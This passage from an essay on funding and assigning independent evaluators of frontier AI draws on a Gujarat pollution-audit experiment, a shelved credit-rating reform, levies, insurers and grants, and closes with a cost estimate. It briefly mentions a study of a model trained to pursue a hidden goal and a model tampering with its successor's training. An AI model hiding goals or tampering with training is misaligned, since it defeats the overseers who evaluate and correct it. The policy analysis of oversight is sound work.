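About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic matter in waste water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped.

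Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The worst polluters improved most because an honest report was much more likely to get them punished than a plant slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

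Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. But in any given year around 30% of the plants submitted no audit, and the reform made no clear difference to that.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the new rules together because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much random assignment, the central fund or the repeat checks achieved on their own.

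The parts also depend on each other. If a fund had paid the auditors but the plants had still chosen them, an auditor known for leniency would have kept getting work. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid the old price, they could not have afforded to take the measurements. Without repeat checks, better-paid auditors could have kept the extra money and invented the readings as before, perhaps while also taking bribes from the plants.

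Auditors under the new rules reported more pollution in the first year, before the accuracy bonus existed, so the other parts of the rules must have had some effect. When the bonus started, reported pollution rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus helped too, but the evidence is weaker than the main result because something else might have changed at the same time. Fear of a repeat check may also have mattered, since audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old rules once a college had recently checked their work there.

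In 2015 the Gujarat regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits. A government that copied only random assignment for AI evaluations could not count on an 80% drop in false reports. The two-year experiment may also have been too short to reveal ways around the rules. Duflo and colleagues mention that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Rechecking an AI evaluation

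Two honest teams measuring a chimney's smoke ten days apart with the same instrument should get similar readings, because the emissions change little in that time. An AI evaluation is harder to repeat. A second team could run some of the same tasks on a saved copy of the model to check whether the first team had run the tests and reported the scores correctly, but this would not show whether the tests were any good. For example, a second team could have reproduced all of METR's widely varying estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon without learning which was right.

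An accuracy bonus is harder still, because the fund has to know the right answer before it can reward anyone for finding it. One solution, a theoretical proposal cited by Duflo and colleagues, is for whoever hires an inspector to secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. In a similar test in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three found the goal. A fund could occasionally give an evaluator such a model without saying so, but this would test honesty as well as skill only if the evaluator could not tell the model from an ordinary one.

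Gujarat also had many more auditors to choose from than frontier AI does. In the first year, 42 firms audited the plants in the study. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the charities and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI probably have only a few hundred specialist staff in total. Most of them work for a handful of organisations, and an evaluator needs weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better when an auditor has to invest a lot in getting to know a client.

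Finally, the Gujarat regulator could shut a factory down. Outside the EU, no government that evaluates frontier models can take comparable action against a developer because of poor evaluation results. So more honest reports might change developers' behaviour less than they changed the factories', unless customers or investors reacted to them.

### A levy paid into a common fund

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to payment by the developer, including levies, funds run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or business customers. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence about which works, but they note that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion in auditing.

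Under a levy, every developer above a certain size pays into a fund, and the fund pays the evaluators. An evaluator that annoys one developer loses no income as long as the fund keeps hiring it. The levy has to be compulsory, because otherwise a company could pressure the fund by threatening to stop paying. It also needs a rule about who selects the evaluator, because if developers kept that power, they could still pick the most lenient one and have the fund pay for it.

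Developers acting together are the most likely to capture the fund. If an industry body ran it, evaluators would have one client instead of six, and that client would represent companies that all prefer lenient standards. If the government ran it, evaluators would face political direction instead. Even a fund with an independent board would be vulnerable to industry pressure whenever the levy came up for renewal, just as drug companies used talks about the FDA's fees to get faster reviews.

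Splitting the cost equally among developers burdens the smallest one most. Shares based on revenue seem fairer, but one company could end up providing half the fund's money, which would give it the most influence in any dispute over the budget.

### Assignment by a regulator, and the rating board that never was

A regulator that assigns evaluators would keep a list of qualified organisations, exclude any with ties to the developer, and choose among the rest by lottery or on merit. The United States nearly adopted a similar system for credit ratings after the financial crisis.

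In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Al Franken, a Democrat from Minnesota. The proposal would have created a board under the SEC to choose which agency gave each new structured finance product its first rating. Representatives of investors would have held most of the seats. The issuer would still have paid for the rating and could have bought more from agencies it picked itself, but investors would always have had one rating from an agency the issuer had not picked.

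The House of Representatives had passed no such plan, and the negotiators who merged the two bills turned the Senate's plan into a study. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, required the SEC to study ways of assigning ratings, then set up a system if it found one necessary or appropriate, using the Senate's version unless it had a better alternative. SEC staff published their study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place the following May, but the SEC never created the board.

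Opponents had reasonably argued that an agency has less reason to do good work when that work is assigned to it, and that investors might treat the chosen agency's rating as government-approved. But the plan failed without being tried. Congress had let the SEC decide whether a system was necessary, so the SEC could drop the matter without formally rejecting it. A law on AI evaluators would need a firm starting date and a system that takes effect if the regulator does nothing.

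The objection about quality is easier to answer, because the regulator could give more work to evaluators whose results others had replicated. Capture is harder to prevent, because the officials who run the list could admit friendly evaluators and exclude harsh ones. A public lottery would limit their influence over who tests whom, but they would still decide who enters it. An administration that shared some White House officials' distrust of the existing safety groups could keep METR off the list. Developers could also object to particular evaluators on security grounds, and each successful objection would make the draw less random.

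### Insurers and business customers

An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits loses money if it underestimates the risk. It could pay an evaluator to examine the developer's models and charge a higher premium if the results were bad. Brundage and colleagues think this would give evaluators better incentives than being paid by the developer. Fire insurers had the same interest in accurate tests when they backed the laboratory that became UL.

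However, an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. Suppose a policy pays out at most $500 million, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cause $50 billion in damage. An evaluation that halved that chance would save society an average of $25 million a year, but would save the insurer only $250,000. If the evaluation cost $800,000, the insurer would not buy it, even though society would save far more than that. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, than to the disasters that most worry frontier evaluators.

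A developer could also choose an insurer that asks few questions, or go without insurance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments should require the developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks. That would create demand for insurance, but an insurer competing for a very large client would still be under some pressure to accept a lenient evaluation. AIUC has a further conflict of interest because it both sells certification and arranges insurance, so it earns more when more companies pass.

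Business customers could also pay for evaluations. A bank that wants to use a new model could fund one alone or with other banks. Customers would face the same free-rider problem as the investors who once paid for credit ratings. They would also concentrate on failures that affect their own business. They might overlook a model that tampers with its successor's training inside the developer, because this might not affect them until it was too late. Some of the biggest customers also have large stakes in the developers, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon does in Anthropic.

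### Public grants to charities

A government could give charities money and let them decide what to examine, instead of running its own tests. METR already gets some funding from the British institute. A charity with enough public money could turn down donors who own shares in Anthropic and would have less need to please a grantmaker with strong views about AI.

The main concern would then be the government's influence as a donor. A minister who disliked a report could let the grant lapse, which is easier and less conspicuous than closing a public body. To guard against this, the government could pay several years in advance and let an outside panel of scientists decide on funding, as many research councils do. But in such a small field, the people best able to judge an application are often friends or rivals of the applicants, so the panel would need some members from other fields, such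 as aviation safety or computer security.

Grants also do nothing about access to unreleased models, so public money would achieve more alongside a legal right of access.

### Several evaluators for the same model

Two evaluators can examine the same model separately and publish both results. This prevents the developer from suppressing the harsher result, which was the problem in the ratings-shopping example. It also makes leniency riskier, because each evaluator knows the other may report any serious fault it leaves out.

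A second evaluator adds more when it differs more from the first. If each misses a given fault 40% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 16% of the time. But two groups that use similar methods and read the same research tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, whenever one misses the fault the other does too, so both miss it 40% of the time and paying for the second evaluation adds nothing.

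A developer could still influence both evaluators by giving them the same limited access, and a foundation that funds both could influence the questions both ask. The evaluators might also compare drafts and settle on the milder wording to avoid an embarrassing disagreement. They should therefore submit their findings to the fund or regulator before seeing each other's. If the two reports differ, readers should get both, with an explanation of why, because a compromise between them would hide how uncertain the results are.

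### A levy on six developers

Suppose a law required each of six developers to pay for two randomly assigned evaluators every year. Assume that an evaluation takes six people four months, as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI did, and that each person costs $400,000 a year, including computing. Assume also that a separate team repeats one-fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, and that five people run the fund.

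| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 evaluations | 12 × 6 people × one-third of a year × $400,000 | $9.6 million |
| Repeat checks | One-fifth of $9.6 million | $1.9 million |
| Running the fund | 5 people × $400,000 | $2.0 million |
| Total | | $13.5 million |
| Each developer's equal share | $13.5 million ÷ 6 | $2.3 million |

For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, $2.3 million is less than one-hundredth of 1%. The assumed costs may well be too low, since evaluators who need a lot of computing could spend far more. But even if each evaluation cost five times as much, the total would be about $60 million, or $10 million per developer. That total is still less than the £66 million a year the British institute reported in 2025.

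Finding the people would be harder than finding the money. If each team completed two evaluations a year, the fund would need six teams, or 36 people, plus staff for the repeat checks. METR lists only 25 technical staff, and the fund would compete with developers for many of the same people.

A small pool of evaluators would weaken the lottery as well. Suppose eight organisations qualify, and two of them have ties to a particular developer. The fund can then draw 15 different pairs from the remaining six. The developer's preferred evaluator among those six would be drawn only one time in three, and always alongside another. If only four organisations qualify and two have ties, only one pair is left, so the selection is no longer random.

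The number of organisations doing evaluations inside developers is currently closer to four than to eight. OpenAI chose four for its pilots, and two of them, Goodfire and Apollo, already had other ties to developers. A fund would therefore have to spend some of its early budget on creating new evaluators. It could let newcomers do the repeat checks before they lead an evaluation, but they would then be checking the work of organisations they hoped to compete with. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by giving the repeat checks to colleges that were never allowed to audit the plants in the study.
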